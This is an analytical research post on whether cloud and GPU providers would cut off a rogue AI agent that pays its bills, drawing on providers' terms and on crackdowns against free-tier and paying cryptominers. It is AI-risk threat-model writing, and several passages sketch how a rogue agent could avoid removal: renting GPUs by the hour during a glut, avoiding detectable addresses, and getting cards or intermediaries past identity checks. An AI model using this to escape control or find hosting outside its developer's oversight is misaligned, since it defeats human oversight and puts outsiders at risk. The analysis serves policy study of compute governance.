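# Would cloud providers cut off a rogue AI that pays its bills? Evidence from paying and non-paying abusers

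## What a provider gains and loses by removing a customer

Compute providers are companies that rent out computers over the internet. They range from large clouds such as Amazon Web Services to hosts with a few racks of servers, and they include neoclouds, which are newer and usually smaller companies that mainly rent out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Every provider has customers it doesn't want, such as people who send spam from its servers, attack other networks, or mine cryptocurrency on machines they never pay for. People who worry about AI risk have added rogue AI agents to this list. A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own behalf, outside the control of its developer or operator. It needs computers to run on, and it might rent them from a provider.

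Cloud providers moved hard against the cryptocurrency miners who flocked to their free offers. Those miners cost the providers money and paid nothing, so the providers had a financial reason to remove them. Whether this precedent applies when a provider discovers a rogue AI that has paid every invoice on time depends on what the provider stands to lose in each case, and that depends on how it sells computing.

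### How providers charge, and what they forbid

A free tier is computing that a provider gives away to attract customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives new customers $100 in credit at sign-up and up to $100 more for trying particular services. Under AWS's free-tier terms, the free account lapses after six months or when the credit runs out, and nobody may collect the credit on more than one account. Google Cloud's *Free cloud features and trial offer* describes a trial worth $300 that lasts up to 90 days. Trial customers can't use GPUs or increase their quotas, and the trial contract also limits them to eight processor cores at a time and forbids cryptocurrency mining. Limits like these cap what one account can cost the provider, so an abuser who wants more free computing has to open more accounts.

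With prepaid credit, the customer loads money first, and the provider deducts from the balance every hour and stops the service when it reaches zero. With billing in arrears, the customer uses the machines first and the provider bills them afterwards. AWS bills monthly, though its customer agreement of June 2026 lets it bill more often when it suspects fraud or a risk of non-payment. A provider that bills monthly in effect lends each customer up to a month of computing.

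The contract also includes an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses and lets the provider act against them. AWS's policy, last updated in July 2021, bars customers from using the service for illegal or fraudulent activity, or to violate the rights of others, promote violence, terrorism or other serious harm, promote child sexual abuse, compromise computers and networks, or send spam. It does not mention AI agents. An agent that had stolen its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from its developer, or that made its money by hacking, would break several of these rules. An agent that ran on a freely downloadable model and paid for its servers through honest freelance programming might break none of them.

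This gap probably wouldn't protect a rogue AI from being cut off. Under its customer agreement, AWS may suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to any third party, could expose AWS or anyone else to liability, or could be fraudulent. AWS may also close any account for any reason with 30 days' notice. Every customer must also declare that it can lawfully enter into contracts, which an AI system signing up in its own name presumably cannot do truthfully.

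A provider with terms like these would rarely lack the right to act, but it has no duty to. AWS reserves the power to investigate violations and disable content, but doesn't promise outsiders that it will use that power. The ordinary procedure can also be slow. When AWS finds prohibited content, its service terms provide for notifying the customer and allowing two business days to remove it before AWS steps in. That is reasonable for a shop with a hacked website, but software that can copy itself could move to another host in that time, so AWS would have to use its faster power of suspension.

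### Three kinds of abuser

Abusers differ in what they pay the provider. A freeloading workload, such as cryptocurrency mining on a free tier, earns the provider nothing. A fraudulent payment, such as one made with a stolen card, looks valid at the time of sale but either fails later or ends up on a victim's bill. A paying abusive workload, such as a spammer's, brings in the normal price every month.

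The activity on the machine and the damage to the outside world can be identical in all three cases, and only the effect on the provider's finances differs. A rogue AI agent could also fall into any of the three. If it strung together free trials or used stolen cards, the provider would have a clear interest in removing it. That interest is less clear if the agent pays with its own money.

### When removal pays

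The model that follows is the author's own. It is a device for keeping the costs apart, and real providers may well decide in other ways. Over some fixed period, say a month, keeping a customer is worth

*p* × *R* − *C* − *H* − *L*

where *R* is the bill for the month, *p* is the probability that the provider really gets the money, and *C* is the running cost of serving the customer, which the provider bears whether or not the money arrives. (The first two terms together are the margin on bills that customers pay, less the cost of serving the ones they don't.) *H* is harm to the provider's other customers, for example when a spammer gets a shared block of internet addresses onto blocklists. *L* is the expected legal and reputational loss: what a fine, a lawsuit or a scandal would cost, weighted by how likely it is.

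Removing a customer also costs the provider money. The first cost, *D*, covers finding the abuser, handling the appeal, and sometimes wrongly treating a legitimate customer as an abuser (a false positive). The second is the vacancy cost, *V*, which is the rent the provider loses until it finds another customer for the machines, minus whatever it saves while they are idle.

If the next tenant pays the same price and gives no trouble, the provider does better to remove the current one when

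(1 − *p*) × *R* + *H* + *L* > *V* + *D*

When a provider removes a paying customer, another customer will rent the freed capacity, so the provider loses only the revenue from the time the capacity sits unused.

*Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (The Business Times, 2026) puts the rent for a B300, one of Nvidia's most powerful GPUs, at $7.19 per GPU-hour on 24 November 2026, citing an index by the startup Liquid Compute. A tenant renting eight of them, a common number for one server, therefore owes $57.52 an hour, or about $42,000 for a 730-hour month. If the provider evicts the tenant and fills the server again within a week, it loses at most 168 hours of rent, about $9,700.

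*V* is slightly lower than that because idle chips draw less electricity, but the difference is probably small. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* calculates the cost of owning the chip from the server's purchase price, power, data-centre space and the cost of capital, and an empty server saves its owner little besides power. The rental price affects *V* more. Thunder Compute's *nvidia b300 pricing*, a vendor's comparison from October 2026, gives list prices from $7.10 an hour at the neocloud Modal to $17.80 at AWS. At the AWS list price, the same empty week costs about $24,000.

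For a tenant who always pays, *p* is 1 and the unpaid part of the bill is zero. The provider then gains by removing the tenant only if the harm to other customers plus the expected legal and reputational loss exceeds $9,700 plus the cost of the removal itself. That threshold is much lower than $42,000, and it becomes easier to meet the longer the tenant stays, because the provider pays for the vacancy once while the harm and legal risk may recur every month.

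Eviction is much easier to justify when payment is doubtful. In the same example, leaving *D* aside, a 23% chance that the month's payment will fail is enough on its own, so a provider that suspects a stolen card doesn't need to assess what the tenant is doing with the machines.

A free-tier miner pays no rent for the provider to replace, so the condition reduces to *C* + *H* + *L* > *D*. Removing the miner saves money from the first hour and, if the provider is short of machines, frees capacity to sell. The only drawbacks are the effort of finding the miner and the risk of removing a genuine trial user. That user wasn't paying either, but might have become a customer, which is the reason for having a free tier.

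Wrongly suspending a paying customer is more serious, but mostly for commercial reasons. Under the AWS customer agreement, neither side is liable to the other for lost profits, and liability is generally capped at what the customer paid for the services in question over the previous twelve months. AWS would therefore not usually face ruinous damages for a mistaken suspension, but it could lose the trust of other customers who run payrolls and hospital systems on its machines if they learned that it cuts people off on suspicion.

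The provider in the model is also a single decision-maker concerned with the whole company's profit. In a real firm, a salesperson on commission may see eviction as a loss of $42,000 a month, and may never get credit for the tenant who replaces the evicted one. The case for eviction could therefore look much weaker inside a real firm than it does in the model.

### Scarcity makes removal cheap

The example assumes that a server stands empty for a week, and *V* is very sensitive to that assumption. A server might stand empty for a day when buyers are queuing, which would cost about $1,400, or for two months in a glut, which would cost $84,000.

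The market in 2026 came near both conditions. In spring, *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, compared trying to rent a GPU cluster to trying to buy drugs. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply, after new American export rules had pushed capacity meant for Chinese customers back onto the market. But the glut was uneven. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, noted that new B300 orders still took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so anyone who needed the chips at once had to rent from a provider that already had them.

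How quickly a provider can replace a removed customer may also depend on the customer's size. In *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese-language report, Elon Musk says that rents are still rising steeply for large clusters with fast internal networks and falling mainly for clusters of under 5,000 GPUs. Musk is an interested party, since SpaceX is building computing capacity to rent out. If he is right, a tenant with eight GPUs is in the part of the market where rents are falling, and a provider might replace a very large rogue tenant sooner than a small one. It would also need to, because 5,000 empty B300s would lose it about $6 million a week in rent at the index rate.

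A change in price can outweigh the cost of the vacancy. The B300 index stood at $7.72 at the end of October 2026. Suppose a provider removes a tenant who signed for a year at that rate and can now get only $7.19 from a replacement. The provider would lose about $37,000 over the year on eight GPUs, nearly four times the cost of the empty week. In a rising market, the provider can gain by removing a tenant. The rate was $4.55 a year earlier, and a provider still bound to a tenant at that price in November 2026 could have made about $15,400 a month more on eight GPUs by finding grounds to evict it. Such a provider would probably look closely for violations of its acceptable use policy.

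If the model is roughly right, providers should tolerate paying abusers more when the rental market is weak. A rogue agent looking for somewhere to run would do best during a glut, with a provider that has loans to repay and unrented capacity.

### Harm to outsiders

*H* covers the provider's other customers, who can complain and leave. But the victims, such as a person who loses savings to a phishing site or a hospital that an agent hacks, are usually not customers. Economists call their losses an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction and that neither buyer nor seller has to count. These losses enter the provider's calculation only through *L*, and only to the extent that someone makes the provider bear them.

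*Security Reputation Metrics* (Korczyński and Noroozian, 2023) argues that internet intermediaries normally have a weak incentive to spend on security. Other parties typically bear the losses from cybercrime that runs through a host, and customers choose hosts by price because they cannot easily see how secure each one is. The argument concerns security investment in general, but it applies at least as well to removing a customer, since the host then loses revenue as well as spending money.

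Suppose a paying tenant with eight B300s will do $1 million of damage to strangers and none to the provider's other customers, and removing it costs $1,000 in staff time and risk of error. If the servers then sit idle for a week, the provider gains by removing the tenant only if it expects to bear more than about 1.1% of the damage. The threshold is about 0.24% if they sit idle for a day and 8.5% if they sit idle for two months. These shares are small, but a provider that expects no lawsuit, regulatory action or bad press expects to bear none of the damage, so in all three cases it would lose money by removing the tenant.

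Real hosts do not all behave as if the share were zero. In *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers*, Noroozian, Korczyński and colleagues (2015), who were helping the Dutch police identify the country's worst hosts, describe vigilant hosts that often remove malicious content within hours of its discovery, others that respond slowly or selectively, and so-called bulletproof hosts that seem to ignore every complaint. All of them sell much the same thing, so the difference must lie in what each expects to suffer for inaction, in what it loses by acting, or in something the model leaves out, such as the owners' scruples. Noroozian and colleagues mention that margins in cheap shared hosting are thin, which would make security a low priority there, but they ask for measurements instead of speculation about hosts' incentives.

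Contracts give a provider little protection when the customer is a rogue AI. AWS customers agree to cover the company's losses if a third party sues over what they did, but AWS would struggle to collect from an AI that has no legal identity and can empty its wallet in seconds. This might push a cautious provider to remove the AI, since a victim who cannot sue it may well try to sue the provider instead.

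Noroozian and colleagues point out that a host typically learns of abuse only after someone reports it, so outsiders do much of the detecting. Spam and phishing produce complaints within hours. An agent that spends its first months earning money lawfully and renting more servers gives nobody a reason to complain to its host, even if it eventually does far more harm than any spammer.

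## Miners who used free computing

Providers could find out about the miners on their free tiers without being told by outsiders, because the providers were paying for the mining. A miner earns cryptocurrency by running huge numbers of calculations, and the main costs are hardware and electricity. A miner on a provider's free machines pays for neither, so mining is profitable however little cryptocurrency it produces.

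Most of the abuse between 2020 and 2022 was at continuous integration (CI) services. When a programmer submits a change to software, a CI service starts a temporary machine, runs the programmer's commands to build and test the software, and reports the result. Those commands can do almost anything, including mine cryptocurrency. Many open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, depended on free CI. The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms*, from May 2021, lists ten services that miners had abused, among them GitHub, GitLab and Microsoft Azure. LayerCI, in *Crypto miners are killing free CI*, attributed the surge to rising coin prices. The total value of cryptocurrencies had risen from $190 billion in January 2020 to $2 trillion in April 2021, which made attacking free tiers worth doing full-time.

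### What a dollar of coin cost the provider

The miners earned very little. *Robbery on DevOps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found 1,974 cases of mining on 11 CI platforms and estimated the revenue at just over $20,000 a month. LayerCI caught one miner who was making about $77 a month at the peak price, and another who was making about $2.50 a month from each machine.

The providers lost far more than the miners gained. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) describes a group that mined cryptocurrency on thousands of free accounts at several providers. Morin, who worked for the cloud-security company Sysdig, estimated that the group would use about $103,000 of GitHub's computing to earn $137, or roughly $750 of computing for each dollar earned. Morin also estimated that each free account cost GitHub $15 a month, which implies that earning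 the $137 would take about 6,900 accounts running for a month, each earning about two cents.

The $750 is probably too high. Morin used the price that GitHub charges customers for its cheapest Linux machine, and GitHub's own cost must be lower. The group also mined obscure coins that were worth very little. But if GitHub's real cost was a tenth of the list price, it still lost $75 for every dollar the miner made. In *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, also for Sysdig, Lang (2022) calculated a ratio of $53 to $1 for a different group, which mined on hijacked cloud accounts and left the account holders with the bill. If these two ratios apply, mining $20,000 of coin a month used roughly $1 million to $15 million of computing at list price.

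With ratios like these, nobody would mine on computing rented at the normal rate. Even a charge of 2% of the list price would have wiped out the profit in Lang's case. A provider could therefore get rid of most miners by charging a small fee, without identifying them. This works because mining earns so little per hour of machine time, so it wouldn't work against an abuser who earns more from the machine than it costs to rent.

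An engineer at the CI provider CodeShip told The Record that some miners did pay the small fees for its accounts, then mined at maximum capacity. A flat fee doesn't rise with use, so the provider can lose money on such a customer even if they pay every bill. In the previous section's model, *R* is then positive but smaller than *C*.

### The crackdown

Travis CI, then one of the main CI services for open-source projects, was early to limit free use. In *The new pricing model for travis-ci.com* (2020), it replaced its free service for public projects with a one-time allowance. Projects that used it up had to pay or apply for more. In *Preventing Crypto Mining Abuse of Free Trials* (2021), it began requiring new trial users to provide a payment card.

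Docker (2021), whose service packaged software automatically, first tried closing the miners' accounts. It had closed about 10,000 by the end of April 2021, but about 2,200 more miners appeared the following week. In June it gave free users 11 days' notice that it would end the free service. GitLab (2021) kept its free service but required a card check, while GitHub (2021) only added an approval step. Heroku, Salesforce's web application host, went furthest and ended all its free plans.

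| Company | Date of effect | Measure | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travis CI | From 2 November 2020 | One-off allowance of about 1,000 Linux minutes for public projects; more on application | Abusers blocked the queues and slowed the service for everyone |
| GitHub | April 2021 | Project maintainers must approve automated runs by first-time contributors; free service continues | Slower service, harm to open-source projects, thousands of hours spent on abuse |
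| GitLab | 17 May 2021 | New free users must provide a valid card to use GitLab's machines | Higher costs, intermittent performance problems, staff working around the clock |
| Docker | 18 June 2021 | End of free automated builds | Higher costs, slower service for paying users, strain on staff |
| Travis CI | 20 October 2021 | New trial users must provide a valid card | Higher costs, performance problems, staff diverted from other work |
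| Heroku | 28 November 2022 | End of all free plans | Staff effort spent on fraud and abuse; focus on business-critical features |

Mining was probably a large part of the abuse at Heroku, though the company's announcement doesn't mention it. *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced 100,723 Heroku accounts to the group Morin described. Morin estimated that a free account costs providers other than GitHub $7 to $10 a month. If each Heroku account ran for only one month, the group took about $700,000 to $1 million worth of computing.

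Smaller companies were less able to afford free computing. SourceHut, a small code-hosting service, limited its CI to paying accounts from May 2021, and in *builds.sr.ht migration* it called this the "one easy measure" that would substantially reduce the abuse. Its founder, DeVault (2021), wrote in *Cryptocurrency is an abject disaster* that the change affected about half of the service's users. Microsoft could have afforded to keep giving open-source projects free CI through Azure, but The Record reports that it stopped the grants in February 2021 and sent those users to GitHub, which it also owns.

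The providers did not act especially quickly. Li and colleagues found mining that had lasted up to 33 months, and GitHub said it had been fighting miners since its CI service began. Providers took the drastic measures only after rising coin prices had made the losses large and closing individual accounts had failed.

### Honest users paid for it

The withdrawals hit thousands of people who had never mined anything. Geerling writes in *Travis CI's new pricing plan threw a wrench in my open source* that he had connected more than 200 open-source projects to Travis CI over eight years, and that he ran out of credits before he saw the announcement. A developer on the mailing list of EPICS (2020), control software for large scientific instruments, noted that a single build could take about 190 minutes. At that length, Travis CI's whole allowance would cover five builds.

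Projects could apply to Travis CI for more free computing, but the conditions were strict. Daniel.haxx.se's *Bye bye Travis CI* (2021), by the developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, describes how curl stopped qualifying after seven and a half years on the service, because Travis CI now excluded projects with commercial sponsors and companies paid him to work on curl. Heroku's free plan had been popular with students, teachers and nonprofits, according to RedMonk's *The End of Heroku's Free Tier* (2022). When Heroku announced the end of the plan, it promised a separate programme for students and nonprofits.

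GitHub's approval step was much less disruptive for developers than Travis CI's withdrawal. In *GitHub actions restrictions*, a message to fellow developers of the scientific software library SciPy, Ralf (2021) called the step a very small inconvenience in return for free CI, whereas the withdrawal had "caused months of pain".

Companies could tolerate this damage because free users were mainly a source of future sales. In its annual report for the year to January 2022, GitLab described its free tier as, among other things, "targeted lead generation for paid customers", and it counted the cost of hosting free users as a sales and marketing expense. Its revenue grew by 66% that year, to $252.7 million. Sales might have grown faster without the card check, but it did no obvious commercial harm.

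The companies also tried to spare the users they most wanted to keep. GitLab exempted paying customers and members of its education and open-source programmes from the card check. Docker promised to protect members of its open-source programme and offered everyone else 20% off a subscription.

Withdrawing free computing may have hurt Travis CI more. *On the rise and fall of CI services in GitHub*, a study of 91,810 code repositories, found that GitHub's CI service became dominant in less than 18 months, as Travis CI declined. The timing doesn't show that the withdrawal caused the decline, because Travis CI already had other problems, including long outages, and GitHub's service was built into the site where these projects kept their code.

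### What a card check screens for

Travis CI said that a card helped establish that a user was legitimate. It checked the card by placing a temporary one-dollar hold on it. Banks normally identify their cardholders, so the check gives some evidence of who the user is, or at least makes it harder for one person to pose as thousands, though it doesn't show what the user plans to run.

GitLab acknowledged that the check was imperfect and described it as one of many barriers that would make abuse harder and more expensive. In January 2022 it waived the check for new users whose project still had CI minutes it had bought. The waiver makes commercial sense, because GitLab had already been paid for the computing. It also suggests that GitLab would accept payment in place of the card check, whatever the user then did with the minutes.

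The check was not even a reliable test of ability to pay. Unit 42 found unpaid balances of up to $190 on some of the mining group's accounts and concluded that the group had used fake or stolen cards. Miners could also move from one free offer to another. Travis CI had announced that changes to its open-source offer had brought abuse there under control, but by October 2021 miners were using up its trial credits instead.

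A rogue AI agent with money would have little trouble with these barriers if it could get a working card or find a person or company to buy CI minutes for it. Lack of a legal identity might stop it from opening a bank account, but then the bank would be screening it, and the CI provider would have no reason of its own to look further.

### Whether the miners' failure to pay was decisive

Some of these companies wanted to spend less on free users anyway. GitLab (2020) cut its free allowance to 400 minutes a month eight months before it introduced the card check. It cited the cost of growth, did not mention miners, and said that 98.5% of free users already used 400 minutes or less. An undated GitLab planning note proposed ending free minutes because "free users are costly". *Moving away from Travis CI* (2020), by the scientific software group rOpenSci, reports that Travis CI's new pricing followed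 a sale to a private equity firm, large layoffs and a push towards its enterprise product. Heroku also announced the end of its free plans as part of a shift towards business customers.

Mining may therefore have given some companies a convenient reason to drop users who cost them money. If so, the crackdown is better evidence that providers act firmly against unpaid bills than that they act firmly against abuse.

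The companies' other complaints are harder to dismiss. Slow builds annoy paying customers whether or not the person ahead of them in the queue has paid. Besides mining, Travis CI complained about people who ran relays for Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Chasing fraud at night also takes staff away from other work.

Yet much of the congestion and fraud came from the miners' attempts to avoid paying, and would have shrunk if they had paid the normal price. When miners pay by the minute rather than a flat fee, their payments can fund more machines and shorten the queue, unless machines are scarce. The staff were chasing people who opened many accounts to get around the limits on free use, and a paying miner would need only one.

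GitHub's case is the best evidence that a provider had a motive beyond money for acting against miners. Miners submitted code to other people's projects to run it there, which put the maintainers of those projects at risk of having their own accounts blocked. GitHub redirected its penalties to the miners' accounts and let maintainers control which newcomers could run code. After maintainers asked for more choice, it added further settings in July (GitHub, 2021). Many of the people GitHub protected paid nothing either, although it had a business interest in keeping open-source developers on its site.

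Still, no company in the table had to give up a profitable customer to stop the mining. Some providers' rules forbid mining whether or not the customer pays. GitLab's staff handbook, for example, lists mining as abuse of its CI machines, and that entry makes no exception for paying customers.

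## Miners who paid for their servers

Some miners paid for their servers, so how providers treated them is a fairly direct test of whether providers are more tolerant of customers who pay. The best-documented case is Hetzner, a German company that rents out servers and storage at low prices. It banned mining in May 2021, said in August 2022 that the ban covered much more than mining, and cut off more than 1,000 machines at once in November 2022.

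### Hetzner's ban and its enforcement

The ban began with Chia, a cryptocurrency that rewards people for setting aside disk space instead of running calculations. A Chia miner first fills disks with very large files, a step called plotting, which requires writing a lot of data. After that, the miner mostly stores the files and occasionally reads them to check for a winning entry.

Hetzner sold disk space cheaply, and according to TechRadar's *This top cloud hosting provider has banned cryptomining*, it noticed a sudden increase in orders for servers with large hard drives. Miners were also renting its Storage Boxes, disk space that customers access over the network. In a tweet translated in *Hetzner Cloud Server Provider Bans Cryptocurrency Mining*, Hetzner complained that the Storage Box miners were straining the host machines' bandwidth and that constant reading and writing would break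 the drives. ForkLog's *Hetzner bans Chia mining after disk wear concerns* (2021) reported on 20 May that the ban covered cloud servers as well as storage.

The complaint about broken drives was probably exaggerated. Chia's creator, Bram Cohen, who had an obvious interest in the matter, replied that plotting can wear out consumer solid-state drives early, but the danger to ordinary hard disks and data-centre drives seems to have been much smaller. The bandwidth complaint is more convincing. Storage Box customers share host machines, so a miner who saturates the connection slows down other paying customers.

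In August 2022 the argument moved to Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency. An Ethereum node is a computer that keeps a copy of the currency's ledger and passes on transactions, and most nodes don't mine anything. Hetzner nevertheless wrote on its Reddit forum that running a single node broke its terms. CryptoSlate's *Data center operator hosting 17% of Ethereum’s nodes* quotes the statement, which rules out anything "even remotely related" to mining, including trading, on every product except colocation. (In colocation, the customer owns the machine and the provider only houses it.)

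Hetzner was telling many customers that they were in breach. CryptoSlate put Hetzner's share of Ethereum nodes at 17%, while The Block's *Host of 10% of Ethereum nodes prohibits crypto usage, discussing consequences* (2022) put it at 10%. The two may have counted differently, for example if one included all nodes and the other only those in data centres. Hetzner said it knew many Ethereum users relied on its servers and that it was discussing what to do about them, but it set no deadline.

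On 2 November, Hetzner acted against a different cryptocurrency, Solana. Solana depends on validators, computers that check transactions and vote on the state of the ledger. Owners of the currency deposit, or stake, coins behind a validator and earn rewards while it works. The Block's *1,000 Solana validators go offline as Hetzner blocks server access* reports that Hetzner blocked all Solana activity on its servers. More than 1,000 validators went offline, and 22% of all staked coins stopped earning rewards.

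Other counts roughly agree. ForkLog puts the share of stake at 20% and cites Sam Padilla, a Google Cloud developer who had monitored the network throughout August and found about 40% of validators at Hetzner. If 1,000 validators were 40% of the total, Solana had about 2,500. The staking operator SolBlaze said in a message that "thousands" were offline, which would have been most of the network and was probably too high. Solana itself kept running, as Unchained noted, so the outage mainly hurt the validators' operators and the people who had staked coins with them.

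Hetzner gave up significant revenue by cutting off these validators. If each paid $300 a month, which is only a guess, 1,000 of them brought in $3.6 million a year. Hetzner removed these paying customers because it objected to what they were running.

Payment may have delayed the block, though. Hetzner waited almost ten weeks after the August statement made clear that its ban on "mining" covered validators. The ban dated from May 2021, more than 17 months before the block, but until the August statement a Solana operator could reasonably have read it as not applying to validators.

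It is less clear how much warning each operator got. CryptoSlate's *Cloud service provider Hetzner blocks access for Solana validators over TOS breach* describes a screenshot of a notice in which Hetzner asked one operator to remove the Solana software. Boorghani's *What Happened When Hetzner Banned Solana Validators*, a weaker source, says the suspensions came without warning. Both accounts could be true if Hetzner sent the notice when it blocked access. In that case, these paying customers got less individual notice than the 11 days Docker had given its free users.

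Hetzner could find the validators unusually easily because they publish their addresses to the rest of the network. Padilla had already counted them from outside with a home-made tool. In the first section's model, the cost of detection, which is part of *D*, was close to zero, and so was the risk of cutting off the wrong customer. A rogue AI agent would have no reason to publish its address.

The block also mostly pushed validators to other hosts rather than shutting them down. Solana executives urged operators to find a friendlier host, and some hosts wanted the business. Hivelocity, which rents out servers, warned validator operators in a blog post about the big clouds' restrictive terms. AWS already hosted many Solana validators, and AWS, Hetzner and the data-centre company Equinix together accounted for 65% of the stake.

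### Flat prices and constant use

A host that charges a flat monthly price relies on most customers leaving their machines idle most of the time. Suppose it owns a server with 32 processor cores that costs $300 a month to run. Because the average customer uses only a tenth of what they rent, the host sells 128 virtual cores on this server at $5 each and takes in $640. A miner who rents four virtual cores and runs them at full capacity pays $20, about 3% of the revenue, but uses an eighth of the machine. Eight such miners would use the whole machine and pay $160 a month, which is less than it costs to run, and the other customers' websites would become very slow.

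A miner who rents a whole physical server doesn't slow down other customers, but still uses extra electricity. If running at full load draws 100 watts more than normal use, the server consumes an extra 73 kilowatt-hours a month. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs the host $14.60, more than a third of the rent on a $40-a-month server.

At a flat price, a miner costs more to serve than the typical replacement, whereas the model assumed that both cost the same. The host therefore saves the difference every month after evicting the miner. In the $40 example, an empty week costs the host about $9 in rent, which these savings recover in under three weeks. So a host can profit from evicting a miner who has never missed a payment or harmed anyone.

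Hetzner's low prices left it little room to absorb the cost of heavy users. In Talk Python's *Hetzner policy changes, regret?*, a customer reports paying $36 for a month at Hetzner after paying $143 the month before at DigitalOcean, another cloud provider. The Hetzner bill included about $6 added by a controversial pricing change. A host can always respond to heavy use by raising prices or tightening limits, but those changes affect every customer, so banning the few heavy users is easier to justify to the rest.

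Some hosts allow mining on plans priced for it. HostEngine (2026) bans mining on its virtual servers, citing noise and the cost of power, but permits it on dedicated servers and on GPU plans that explicitly allow it. ThoughtWave's *Acceptable Use Policy* allows mining only with written authorisation and on a dedicated plan for mining, because unauthorised mining slows the service for other customers. Hetzner makes a similar exception for colocation, since any disks that wear out belong to the customer.

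A cloud that bills by the hour has much less reason to object to mining. It charges for every hour the machine is on, however heavily the customer uses it, so a miner who runs it all month pays for all 730 hours. The extra electricity also costs little compared with the rent on expensive hardware. The server with eight B300 GPUs from the first section rents for $57.52 an hour. If it draws 10 kilowatts more at full load than when idle, the extra power costs $2 an hour at the same 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is 3.5% of the rent, compared with 36.5% for the $40 server.

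A rogue AI that rented GPUs by the hour and ran them constantly would therefore not burden its provider the way miners burdened Hetzner, and would look like a good customer. The cost argument could still apply to an agent that ran on cheap flat-price servers and rented access to AI models elsewhere, but only if it used those servers unusually heavily.

### The large clouds extend their bans to paying customers

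If hourly billing removes the cost problem, the large clouds should have accepted paying miners, and for a while some did. In February 2022, someone asked on Microsoft's help forum whether a pay-as-you-go customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, could mine cryptocurrency. The accepted answer in *Can we do crypto mining in azure pay as you go subscription?* (Microsoft Q&A) was that free accounts couldn't mine, while paying accounts could but would lose money.

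On 1 December 2022, Microsoft changed its terms to bar all customers from mining cryptocurrency without its written approval. It did little to publicise the change, which went unnoticed until a post on a Microsoft partner forum drew attention to it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft bans cryptocurrency mining on Azure without pre-approval* (2022). BetaNews' *Microsoft slaps cryptomining ban on Azure users* quotes Microsoft's explanation that the rule applied immediately to new licences but to existing ones only on renewal. Under these terms, a customer who had renewed for a year in November 2022 could have kept mining until the following November, though Microsoft advised everyone to ask for approval anyway.

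Microsoft told The Register that it might consider giving that approval for testing and for research into security detection, according to the report quoted in Slashdot's *To Protect Its Cloud, Microsoft Bans Crypto Mining From Its Online Services*. A customer who only wanted to mine for profit would not seem to qualify, even if they paid the bill.

Some of Microsoft's competitors had already restricted mining. The Block's *Microsoft prohibits crypto mining on online services without permission* reported that Google Cloud already required approval, while AWS banned mining only for users of its free tier. Windows Central's *Microsoft quietly bans crypto mining on its cloud services* also lists restrictions at Oracle, DigitalOcean and the French host OVH. DigitalOcean's restriction dates from at least December 2020, when a moderator cited it on the company's forum, and its *Acceptable Use Policy*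 still forbids mining without explicit written permission.

AWS changed its terms the most. A copy of its service terms from August 2022, preserved in Diffchecker's *AWS terms and conditions*, has no mining clause among the terms that apply to all services. By August 2025, AWS had added a clause barring mining without its prior written approval. AWS removed the approval exception in the May 2026 version, which bans mining outright. The tracking service ConductAtlas (2026) found the same clause in a version it captured on 2 October.

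| Provider | Date | Could a paying customer mine? |
|---|---|---|
| DigitalOcean | December 2020 | Only with explicit written permission |
| Hetzner | May 2021 | No |
| AWS | August 2022 | Yes, outside the free offers |
| Hetzner | August 2022 | No, nor run nodes or trading software, except in colocation |
| Google Cloud | December 2022 | Only with approval |
| Microsoft | December 2022 | Only with written approval |
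| AWS | August 2025 | Only with written approval |
| AWS | May 2026 | No |

AWS's earlier free-tier terms, from July 2025, let it suspend someone who mined on a free offer or just charge them the standard rate. The option to charge suggests that AWS was mainly worried about not being paid. That worry doesn't explain its later flat ban on mining, and the one-sentence clause that imposes the ban gives no reason for it.

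### Why ban someone who pays by the hour?

Microsoft gave The Register two reasons: mining can disrupt or impair its services, and it often goes together with fraud and unauthorised use of customers' accounts.

Disruption is a weak reason on its own to ban mining, because plenty of legitimate work, such as rendering films or training AI models, also runs machines at full load for weeks. The small host Raff Technologies lets customers run their processors at 100% indefinitely as long as the work is "genuine", but it bans mining of any coin by any method, so load alone can't explain its ban.

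The link to fraud is a better explanation. People who hijack cloud accounts very often use them to mine, because mining turns stolen computing into money without needing a customer. Blockworks' *Google now offering $1M crypto mining attack protection* cites a September 2022 Google report that found mining in 65% of cases involving compromised cloud accounts. TechRadar's *AWS systems targeted by crypto mining scam using hijacked IAM credentials* reports on a campaign, described by Amazon, in which most of the miners were running within minutes of the break-in.

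Google's 65% is the share of hijacked accounts that mine, but a provider that spots a miner needs to know the share of mining accounts that are hijacked. That also depends on how many honest customers mine, and at Lang's ratio of $53 to $1, hardly any would. Suppose one account in 1,000 is hijacked, 65% of those mine, and one honest account in 10,000 mines too. Then about 87% of mining accounts are hijacked. All of these inputs except the 65% are invented, but the result would be high for any numbers in which honest mining is rare.

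A blanket ban lets the provider stop a machine as soon as it detects mining, without working out whether the account holder or an intruder started it. Without the ban, the provider would have to ask, and the bill would keep growing while it waited for an answer. The provider also gives up almost no revenue by banning mining.

The bans at the large clouds are poor evidence that providers will turn away paying customers, because almost no miners were offering to pay them. Hetzner did have a large group of paying miners to lose, but its flat price may have made some of them unprofitable to serve. Neither case shows whether a provider would cut off a customer who pays well, costs little to serve and harms only outsiders.

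Cloud providers would also find it hard to ban rogue AI the way they ban mining. The mining ban works because mining is easy to define and honest customers don't miss it. But a growing share of honest customers rent GPUs to run AI agents, so a provider that banned autonomous agents would lose some of its best business. It would instead have to investigate which agents were rogue, which a blanket ban would let it avoid.

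Cost and fraud don't fully explain Hetzner's ban. It also covers trading software, which needn't wear out disks or keep a processor busy, and Hetzner had plenty of evidence that its Solana operators were real customers with a real purpose. Hetzner may have wanted a rule broad enough that its staff would never have to argue about what counts as mining. Solana validators also use a lot of memory and bandwidth, which might be why Hetzner dealt with them before the Ethereum nodes it had complained about in August.

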